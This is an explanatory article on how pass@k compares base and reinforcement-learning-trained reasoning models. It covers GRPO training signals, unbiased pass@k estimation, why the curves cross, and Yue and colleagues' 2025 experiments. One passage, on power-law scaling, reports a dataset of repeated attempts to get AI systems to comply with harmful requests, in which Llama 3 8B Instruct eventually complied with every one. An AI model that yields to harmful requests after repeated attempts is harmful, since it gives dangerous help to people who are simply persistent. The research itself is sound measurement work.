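# Pass@k comparisons between base and reasoning models: what many attempts from a base model do and do not show

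## Base models, reasoning models and the question of where the gains come from

Researchers use pass@k comparisons to study how training changes a language model. They give the model k tries at each problem, count a problem as solved if at least one try is correct, and compare the scores before and after training. Since 2025, most of these comparisons have involved reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Much of these models' strength in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Researchers disagree about whether this training enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before or makes it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

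### Pretraining, sampling and chains of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its later reasoning models. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further.

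A base model continues text, even when that text is a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. He also shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly begins with George W. Bush, then runs on into executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. The model has the relevant knowledge but lacks the habit of answering. Instruction tuning builds that habit through more next-token training on requests paired with good responses. It is one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

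A program generates text from a model by drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. The same prompt therefore yields different responses on different runs. An attempt is one complete response to one problem, sampled independently of the others. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. If a token has probability $p$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its weight becomes $p^{1/T}$, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the less likely one drops to about 9% at temperature 0.6. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so extra attempts only repeat the first.

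A chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before its final answer. It helps because the model conditions each new token on the text it has already written, so later steps can use earlier results. Reasoning models tend to write long chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model of the same name averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, compared with 711 output tokens for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI. Experimenters have to limit the number of tokens per attempt, and an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong.

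### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Most open reasoning models are trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) introduced the name for a training stage in which a model receives a reward only if a verifier confirms that its response is correct. In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against unit tests. It returns 1 or 0, sometimes with a small extra reward for following the required format.

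In each round of training, the current model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch, the verifier marks them, and a parameter update raises the probability of the token sequences that passed and lowers the probability of those that failed. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts. Training includes no worked solutions, so the model learns only from attempts it sampled itself.

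Researchers disagree about the source of gains like the one in DeepSeek's best-known run, which raised the average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, sampled at temperature 1. The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

The RLVR training loop pushes up the model's average success probability over the training problems, where a problem's success probability is the chance that a single attempt at it passes. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% on one problem counts as much as raising it from 0% to 10%, so RLVR gives no extra weight to problems the model has never solved.

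How far each attempt moves the model depends on the algorithm. The most common one in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second network, typically of similar size to the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the "advantage" of attempt $i$ is

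$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

or in words, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more likely and a negative value makes them less likely. (The full objective also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and adds a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.)

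If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one passes, training reinforces it more strongly because its advantage is about +3.9, while the other fifteen each have an advantage of about −0.26.

If none of the 16 attempts passes, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The denominator is also zero, so implementations set the advantage by convention. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, defines all advantages in such a group as zero. The same happens when all 16 pass. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general rule that the strength of a problem's learning signal is the standard deviation of its group's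 rewards, which is highest when half the attempts pass and zero when all pass or all fail. When every attempt gets the same reward, only the KL term still acts, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out, and that term does not depend on whether the answers are right.

So a model can learn from a problem directly through GRPO only if at least one attempt at it succeeds during training. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a group of 16, that probability is 85% if the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, and 98% if it solves it once in a thousand. Larger groups help, but they take more compute to generate. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, which lowers the 85% to 53%.

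In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, with groups of four attempts. Of 800 groups, 54.75% were entirely wrong and 14.5% entirely right, so more than two thirds contributed nothing to training. Accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4%, whereas with groups of eight it reached 81.7%. The starting accuracy is suspiciously low. In Lambert and colleagues' evaluations, which used different prompting, the older and smaller Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scores 83.8% on the same benchmark. Some of the all-wrong groups may have reflected trouble with the answer format more than with the arithmetic.

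Developers can work around empty groups in several ways. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards every problem whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with one fixed group size, hard problems are the most likely to be discarded, which shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty. Nie and colleagues instead score every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1 regardless of the rest of the group, so even an all-wrong group makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts. The dead zone therefore comes from scoring attempts relative to their group, and other forms of RLVR need not have it.

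A problem can become easier even if it provides no training signal itself. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on problems it sometimes solves can raise its chances on those it has never solved. How often that happens is an empirical question, and much of the later argument depends on it.

### What a "base" curve may start from

The starting model is the model from which a given RLVR run began, and the RL-trained model is the one that comes out. The starting model is not always a base model. It was in DeepSeek's run above, which applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base without any instruction tuning and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model has since been known as the "zero" setting. DeepSeek-R1, the model DeepSeek offered to the public, was not trained this way. It went through fine-tuning on thousands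 of conversational reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning, then more fine-tuning, then more reinforcement learning.

Other runs start from models that have already been trained beyond the base stage. Lambert and colleagues put RLVR last, after instruction tuning and preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of responses where one is better than the other. *DeepSeekMath* began its reinforcement learning from an instruction-tuned model. Some runs start from a distilled model, a student trained on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. DeepSeek distilled R1 by fine-tuning smaller open models on 800,000 samples it had generated, mostly with R1, and used no reinforcement learning on the students.

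*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which set off much of the debate, uses all three kinds. Its mathematics experiments keep to the zero setting. Its experiments on code and on problems with images follow the open-source projects, which usually start from instruction-tuned models because zero training is unstable and works less well in those areas.

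| Starting model | Training before RLVR | RL-trained model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining only | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Pretraining only | SimpleRLZoo model | Yue and colleagues |
| DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B | Instruction tuning | DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | *DeepSeekMath* |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Instruction tuning | CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B | Yue and colleagues |
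| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Instruction and preference tuning | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | Lambert and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation from R1 | DeepCoder-14B | Yue and colleagues |

Names don't reliably show what kind of model a comparison starts from. CodeR1-Zero, for example, was trained from an instruction-tuned model despite the "Zero" in its name. Published plots often label the less-trained model "base" whichever row of the table it belongs to, as Yue and colleagues do for their code and image results.

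A pass@k comparison shows less about pretraining when the starting model is not a true base model. Suppose DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the starting model for DeepCoder, could solve everything DeepCoder solves if given enough attempts. That would show that this round of RLVR added no new problems, but not that the ability came from pretraining, because the starting model had already learned from R1's chains of thought, which R1 had learned to produce partly through reinforcement learning. Even a true base model may have learned from another model's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

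### New problems, or old ones more reliably?

A famous example of real discovery through reinforcement learning is the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in one of its 2016 games against the champion Lee Sedol. Professionals found the move baffling and later admired it. In the slides for their conference talk, Yue and colleagues ask whether language models have had an "AlphaGo moment", that is, whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it produce more reliably what it could already produce.

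DeepSeek's own account supports both views. The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* describes self-checking and reflection emerging during training without being taught. An appendix attributes the base model's ability to generate plausible candidate solutions to its long exposure to mathematics and code, and says reinforcement learning picks out the good ones. Lambert calls this second idea the elicitation theory of post-training. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a good team can make much faster over a season without replacing it. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 after its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But he expects the theory to hold only for light post-training. DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU hours on the reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of the GPU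 hours used for pretraining, and developers have increased that share a great deal since.

A claim that a base model "could already solve" a problem needs to specify a number of attempts, because the answer can change with that number. At temperature 1, practically every sequence of tokens has a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts a base model could produce any proof that fits within its token limit, and so could a program that picks tokens at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the model should succeed within a feasible number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

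Forecasts of AI progress depend on which side is closer to the truth. If RLVR only makes rare successes common, it stops improving a given starting model once that model reliably solves the problems it used to solve occasionally, and further progress requires better base models or better teachers. If RLVR also lets the model solve new problems, more RLVR can keep improving it after that point, and a forecast based on pretraining alone will be too low.

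Where the gains come from also matters in practice to anyone who has to judge a model before this kind of training, such as a developer deciding whether to publish a base model's parameters. A test with one attempt per problem measures average behaviour, which can understate what a model is capable of, as Yue and colleagues note. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME when its training began and 77.9% after 10,400 steps. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have had little warning of the second, and would want to know whether a few hundred more attempts per problem could have provided that warning.

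## How pass@k is calculated and why two models' curves can cross

A few hundred extra attempts can raise a model's score a lot or hardly at all, depending on how its successes fall across the problems. Since $k$ independent attempts at a problem with success probability $p$ all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@k is the average of that quantity over the $N$ problems in a benchmark:

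$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

At $k=1$ this is just the average success probability.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems that Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing Python, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With ten attempts, the formula gives a nearly 100% chance of solving the easiest problem at least once, compared with 84% for the middle one and 5% for the hardest. With a hundred attempts, the chance is nearly 100% for the first two and 39% for the hardest.

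Pass@k depends on how success probability varies across problems as well as on its average. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, the benchmark Chen and colleagues built, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a success probability of 0.288, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them. Even a hundred attempts solved fewer because the model nearly always solved some problems and almost never solved others.

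### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Experimenters can't observe $p$ directly, so the obvious approach is to make exactly $k$ attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which reported a "success rate at B" for a system that translated pseudocode into C++. This was the share of programs the system got right within B trials. The system tried candidate programs in order of estimated probability, so the trials weren't independent and the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ doesn't describe them.

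Even with independent attempts, the simple count is noisy, since each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate for each problem

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of the $n$, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain no correct attempt. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts were correct and we want pass@3. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is $1-56/120$, or about 0.533.

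Estimating $p$ as $2/10$ and plugging it into the population formula gives $1-0.8^3 = 0.488$. This is equivalent to drawing three attempts from the pool of ten with replacement. Because the same failure can be drawn more than once, three failures are more likely than they are without replacement, and the pass@3 estimate is lower.

The estimator's 0.533 is preferable even though the true pass@3 would be 0.488 if the success probability were exactly 0.2. The experimenter knows only that 2 of 10 attempts passed, and another ten might have produced one success or three. Over many repetitions with $p=0.2$, the shortcut averages 0.451, while the estimator averages the correct 0.488. The shortcut is too low on average because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, so underestimating $p$ lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. Chen and colleagues found that the gap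 doesn't fully close even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. A model can therefore look better under the shortcut because someone sampled it more times.

The estimator has no such bias because any $k$ of the $n$ independent attempts are themselves $k$ independent attempts, so they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Averaging over every possible choice of $k$ attempts leaves that expected value unchanged and reduces the noise. For a problem with $p=0.2$, the standard deviation of estimated pass@3 is 0.50 with three attempts and 0.25 with ten. Yang (2026) notes in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* that no unbiased estimator based on the same success counts has lower variance.

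Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for values of $k$ up to 100. The binomial coefficients are then enormous (the number of ways to choose 100 items from 200 has 59 digits), so programs multiply small factors instead. The routine printed in *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of hardware-design tasks, computes

$$1-\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

For 2 correct attempts out of 10, the product is $(1-3/9)(1-3/10) = 0.467$, which again gives 0.533.

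The pass@k formula assumes that the $n$ attempts are complete, independent tries by the same model under the same conditions. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting unit tests as attempts inflates scores. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests has failed the task, but with $n=10$ and $c=4$, the formula gives it a pass@5 of 0.976. A program that passes 2 of 5 tests gets a pass@5 of 1. In the paper's benchmark of simulated coding agents, this mistake inflated scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the agents were simulated, the experiment shows how large the error can be, but not how often evaluators make it.

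The other requirement, $n \geq k$, limits how far a curve can extend. Ten attempts give no estimate of pass@20 without further assumptions about the success probabilities. A run of failures also doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the "rule of three" from statistics, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success probability at about 3/128, or 2.3%, after no successes in 128 attempts. A problem with a success probability of 1% has a 28% chance of producing no success in 128 attempts. With a few hundred more tries, the model may therefore solve some of the problems that a pass@128 evaluation records as unsolved.

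More sophisticated statistics can't get around this limit. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) presents a method that could certify, for one pair of models, that reinforcement learning increased the share of problems the model solves at least half the time, but nothing about the share it has any chance of solving.

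### Why hard problems control the curve at large k

When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-pk}$, so the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts depends on how $k$ compares with $1/p$. For an even chance of solving a problem, a model needs one attempt if $p$ is 0.5, 14 if it is 0.05, 69 if it is 0.01 and 693 if it is 0.001. By a hundred attempts, pass@k on easy problems is already close to 1, so any further rise in the curve comes from problems whose success probability is around 1% or lower.

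Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, express this as a weighted average. For each threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, let $G(\tau)$ be the share of problems the model solves with probability at least $\tau$ (they call it Cover@τ). Then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At $k=1$, every threshold has equal weight. At $k=100$, 63% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.01 and 99% is on thresholds below 0.05. Pass@100 is therefore almost the same whether a model solves a problem on 10% or 90% of attempts.

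In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far such curves can climb. They made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and tracked coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. On competitive programming problems, coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% for Google's small Gemma-2B. On a sample of 128 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.27% to 57% for Pythia-160M, a tiny research model. The mathematics check compared only final answers, so it could also reward lucky guesses. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

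For most combinations of model and task, Brown and colleagues could fit the coverage $c$ after $k$ attempts with the curve

$$c \approx \exp(ak^b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants, both negative when coverage climbs towards 100%. Over wide ranges, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly similar number of percentage points. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. Models from the same family also had curves of much the same shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale, so that a weaker model needed some fixed multiple of a stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage.

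In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain a puzzling feature of the fitted curve. On each problem, the chance of still having no success shrinks exponentially with $k$, but across the whole benchmark, the negative logarithm of coverage shrinks only as a power of $k$, which is far slower. This negative logarithm is close to the unsolved share of problems when that share is small.

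Their answer lies in the spread of success probabilities. As $k$ grows, the easier problems drop out of the unsolved share and the ones that remain have ever smaller success probabilities, so the average improves more and more slowly. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the unsolved share after $k$ attempts would be

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

or about 1% after a hundred attempts and 0.1% after a thousand, even though every problem in the mix improves exponentially. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the unsolved share falls like $k^{-b}$ when the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$, and that under mild conditions the converse holds too. A smaller $b$ means that more problems crowd close to zero and the curve rises more slowly.

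They tested this on Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models and on a separate dataset of attempts to get AI systems to comply with harmful requests. Both datasets had the predicted pile-up of success probabilities near zero, except for Llama 3 8B Instruct. That model complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of tries, so it had no such pile-up, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

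Schaeffer and colleagues also use the relationship to forecast pass@k at much larger $k$, by fitting a distribution to the success probabilities. On simulated data, this estimated the exponent $b$ with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the coverage curve. The method can exceed the $n \geq k$ limit only by assuming a shape for the distribution below about $1/n$, which the experiment can't resolve. Any claim about what a base model could do with a million attempts, based on a few hundred, requires an assumption of this kind.

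### When two curves cross

An example adapted from Dragoi and colleagues shows how curves can cross. Model A solves every problem half the time. Model B solves 60% of the problems every time and the rest never. With one attempt, B leads by 60% to 50%. With two, A rises to 75% and B stays at 60%. B is more reliable on the problems it can solve, but extra attempts don't help it solve the others.

A more realistic case has problems of several difficulties. The following figures are invented, with "trained" meaning after RLVR:

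| Share of problems | Success probability, base | Success probability, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0 |

Training has greatly improved the model on four fifths of the problems, left a tenth unchanged, and eliminated a one-in-a-hundred chance on the last tenth. Base pass@1 is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.01$, or 22.2%. For the trained model it is 58.1%. With more attempts, the scores become:

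| Attempts per problem | Base pass@k | Trained pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 58.1% |
| 10 | 57.9% | 80.9% |
| 11 | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 46 | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| 47 | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| 256 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

The curves cross at 47 attempts. By then both models almost certainly solve the easiest 40% of problems. On the next 40%, the trained model is still ahead because the base model hasn't yet solved about a tenth of them, which lowers its overall score by 3.6 percentage points. On the hardest 20%, the base model has solved 38% and the trained model 19%, which gives the base model a 3.8-point advantage. So the base model takes the lead when its advantage on the hardest problems exceeds the trained model's remaining advantage on the medium ones.

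Wang and colleagues similarly explain the crossings that Yue and colleagues reported by saying that training pushes success probabilities towards 1 on some problems and lowers them on others. The invented example was built to work this way, but for real models the explanation has to be checked problem by problem, because many different sets of changes can produce the same pair of average curves.

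If training raised or preserved the success probability on every problem, the trained model's pass@k would be at least as high as the base model's at every $k$. So if the base model truly overtakes the trained one at some $k$, training must have lowered the success probability on at least one problem. Dragoi and colleagues prove that if, for every threshold $\tau$, one model has at least as large a share of problems with success probabilities above $\tau$, it can't fall behind at any $k$. For the curves to cross, each model must therefore have the larger share at some threshold. If training shifted the base model's curve sideways, as moving to a stronger model in the same family does in Brown and colleagues' data, the two curves would never cross.

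The curves can cross even if the trained model still has some chance of solving each problem. Suppose training had cut the success probability on the last tenth of problems to 0.001 instead of 0. The crossover would move only from 47 attempts to 49, and both models would approach 100% as the number of attempts grew. At 256 attempts, the trained model would score 91.5% instead of 89.2%, a difference that a benchmark of 30 competition problems could easily miss.

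A crossover also doesn't rule out new abilities. If the base model instead had no chance on half of the problems in the third row, 5% of the total, and training raised the success rate on them to 0.5, then with unlimited attempts the base model would reach 95% and the trained model would still reach only 90%. The curves would cross even though the trained model can solve problems the base model never could, because it lost the ability to solve twice as many problems as it gained.

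The exact crossover is also hard to measure. At 47 attempts the models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is less than one problem on a benchmark of 500. Yang therefore accepts a crossover only if confidence bands covering the whole range of $k$ show the trained model ahead at small $k$ and behind at large $k$. In the example, the gap at 100 or 256 attempts would be much easier to establish than where the curves meet.

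### Equal and unequal numbers of attempts

When people say that a base model "matches" the trained one after some number of attempts, they can mean either of two comparisons. In the example, the base model needs 11 attempts to exceed the trained model's one-attempt score of 58.1%, but it needs 47 to overtake the trained model when both get the same number of attempts.

Given enough attempts, the base model will almost certainly match the trained model's single-attempt score. Base pass@k never falls as $k$ grows, and it approaches the share of problems that the base model has any chance of solving. The trained model's pass@1 is fixed, so the base model will catch up whatever training did, unless that score is higher than this share.

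The same result can occur with a trained model that improved on every problem. Suppose its success probability is 0.95 on the easiest 40% of problems, 0.5 on the next 40% and 0.05 on the hardest 20%. Its pass@1 is 59%, which the base model again exceeds with 11 attempts, but its pass@$k$ never falls below the base model's at the same $k$. Reporting only that the base model matches the trained one after 11 attempts therefore wouldn't distinguish this model from the earlier one, which lost its chance of solving a tenth of the benchmark.

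The unequal comparison is still useful for judging cost. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues, and it solved 56% of them, compared with 15.9% with one attempt. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80, while one attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. This is useful to a developer whose unit tests can pick out the working solution. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o could solve issues that the DeepSeek model couldn't, because GPT-4o had only one try at each.

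In their main plots, Yue and colleagues give the base and trained models the same number of attempts. They also treat the base model's pass@256 as a rough upper bound on what training could achieve, and define a "sampling efficiency gap" between it and the trained model's pass@1. In the invented example, this gap is 40.4 percentage points for the trained model that lost a tenth of the problems and 39.5 for the one that improved everywhere. The gap measures how much reliability a model still lacks on problems the base model can sometimes solve, but it doesn't show whether training lost any problems.

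Two models given the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of computation. Base and trained models have the same number of parameters, so they use about the same computation per token, but one may write much longer attempts. Models of different sizes also differ in computation per token. When Brown and colleagues fixed the total computation instead of the number of attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70B version on three of four tasks because it could make more attempts. On the fourth, competitive programming, the 70B model was almost always the better choice.

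### Majority voting, best-of-N and success on every attempt

A correct attempt counts toward pass@k even if no one could tell it from the incorrect ones. Yue and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to know which problems a model can solve, and a method that has to select one answer may discard a correct one. Other ways of scoring many attempts can rank the same two models differently.

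Majority voting takes the most common final answer. With enough attempts, it solves exactly the problems where the correct answer is the model's most common one, so a 1% chance of success usually adds nothing to the score. Suppose that in the worked example, wrong answers vary widely on problems a model solves half the time, while on harder problems one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. With many attempts, majority voting would then score the base model at 40% and the trained model at 80%. The base model would not overtake the trained model, however many attempts each made.

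In best-of-N, a scoring method picks one of N attempts, so the result depends on how good the scorer is. Chen and colleagues point out that best-of-N with a perfect scorer equals pass@N. They tried an imperfect and a perfect scorer on a further-trained version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, picking the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token raised the solve rate to 44.5%. Picking one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%.

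The strictest option is to require every attempt to succeed, which replaces $1-(1-p)^k$ with $p^k$. This is the extreme case of G-Pass@k, which requires a chosen share of attempts to be correct. The strict version suits situations where a user runs the model once and needs it to work, which Jiang and colleagues argue is typical of coding agents. Unlike pass@k, it depends more on the problems a model almost never fails as $k$ grows, and hard problems contribute almost nothing. With ten attempts per problem, the base model in the worked example gets all ten right on 0.04% of problems and the trained model on 24%. Their pass@10 scores are 57.9% and 80.9%, respectively.

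## The 2025 experiments in which base models caught up

Researchers had seen base models catch up in this way before 2025. *DeepSeekMath* described the effect in 2024 for one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks, and Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) credit that paper with observing it first. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) report a small experiment with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, in which pass@k dropped quickly during reinforcement learning and did not recover.

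In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published a much broader comparison. For mathematics and code, they tested RL-trained models that other groups had released, each against its starting model. For problems with images, they did the RL training themselves.

| Area | Starting model | RL training | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 base models (7B, 14B, 32B) | SimpleRLZoo | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23, AIME24 |
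| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Qwen2.5-32B base | Oat-Zero; DAPO | AIME24 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Code-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the mathematics results came from the SimpleRLZoo models. Their developers trained them with GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewarded only correct answers. Most of those problems are much easier than the AIME problems in the evaluation. Yue and colleagues added the Oat-Zero and DAPO models because both were known for high AIME scores.

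### Sampling settings

Both models in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved problems first so that it follows the expected format. Without them, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical text. Some of the RL-trained models' lead at one attempt may therefore come from learning to format answers properly. Omitting the examples also hurt the base models at every other $k$, so it can't explain why they scored higher at large $k$.

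Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and allowed 16,384 tokens per attempt, or about twice that for the DeepCoder pair. They chose the temperature because the base model got worse above 1.0, while the RL-trained model changed little. They also used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

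Each model made 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME24. On the Olympiad benchmark, the Qwen models made 128 attempts and the weaker Llama model made 1,024. Each curve extends to the full number of attempts, so its last point is the share of problems solved at least once. Extra attempts beyond that number would have made the last point less noisy. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so one lucky success on an otherwise unsolved problem raises the last point by 3.3 percentage points.

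### What happened to the curves

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored higher. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, where many answers are complicated expressions that are hard to guess, the 32B base model led its RL-trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. On AIME24, the RL-trained model's initial lead of nearly 30 points also disappeared.

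The code and image experiments gave similar curves. The code results matter most for the objection that base models succeed by guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Guessing is a greater concern on AIME problems, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999 and a base model with 1,024 tries could sometimes be right by chance. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues also read a sample of the written reasoning by hand. Distillation gave a different result, with the distilled model's curve well above the base model's throughout.

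All of these models are small by the standards of commercial systems. Yue and colleagues wanted to test DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had to host it themselves, at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a single stream would need around 71 days to produce 1,024 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of AIME24's 30 problems. They instead tested Magistral-Medium, which the French company Mistral had trained from its Mistral-Medium-3 model using only reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, Magistral solved about 7 more problems than its starting model on AIME24 and about 8 more on the following year's AIME. With more attempts, the gap narrowed steadily until little or nothing remained. This result is weaker than the one for the small models, because a lead that shrinks to zero doesn't show that training made the model unable to solve problems it could solve before. The gap would also close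 if both models could solve nearly every problem in the benchmark.

### Coverage over one training run

The released models differ in data, software and training length, so it's hard to tell from them when coverage starts to fall. Yue and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics with answers that a program can check. They kept another 821 problems for testing and used MATH500 as a test on less similar material. Each step used 256 problems with 8 attempts at each. These are the scores under GRPO, in per cent, with pass@1 first and pass@256 second:

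| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, test problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

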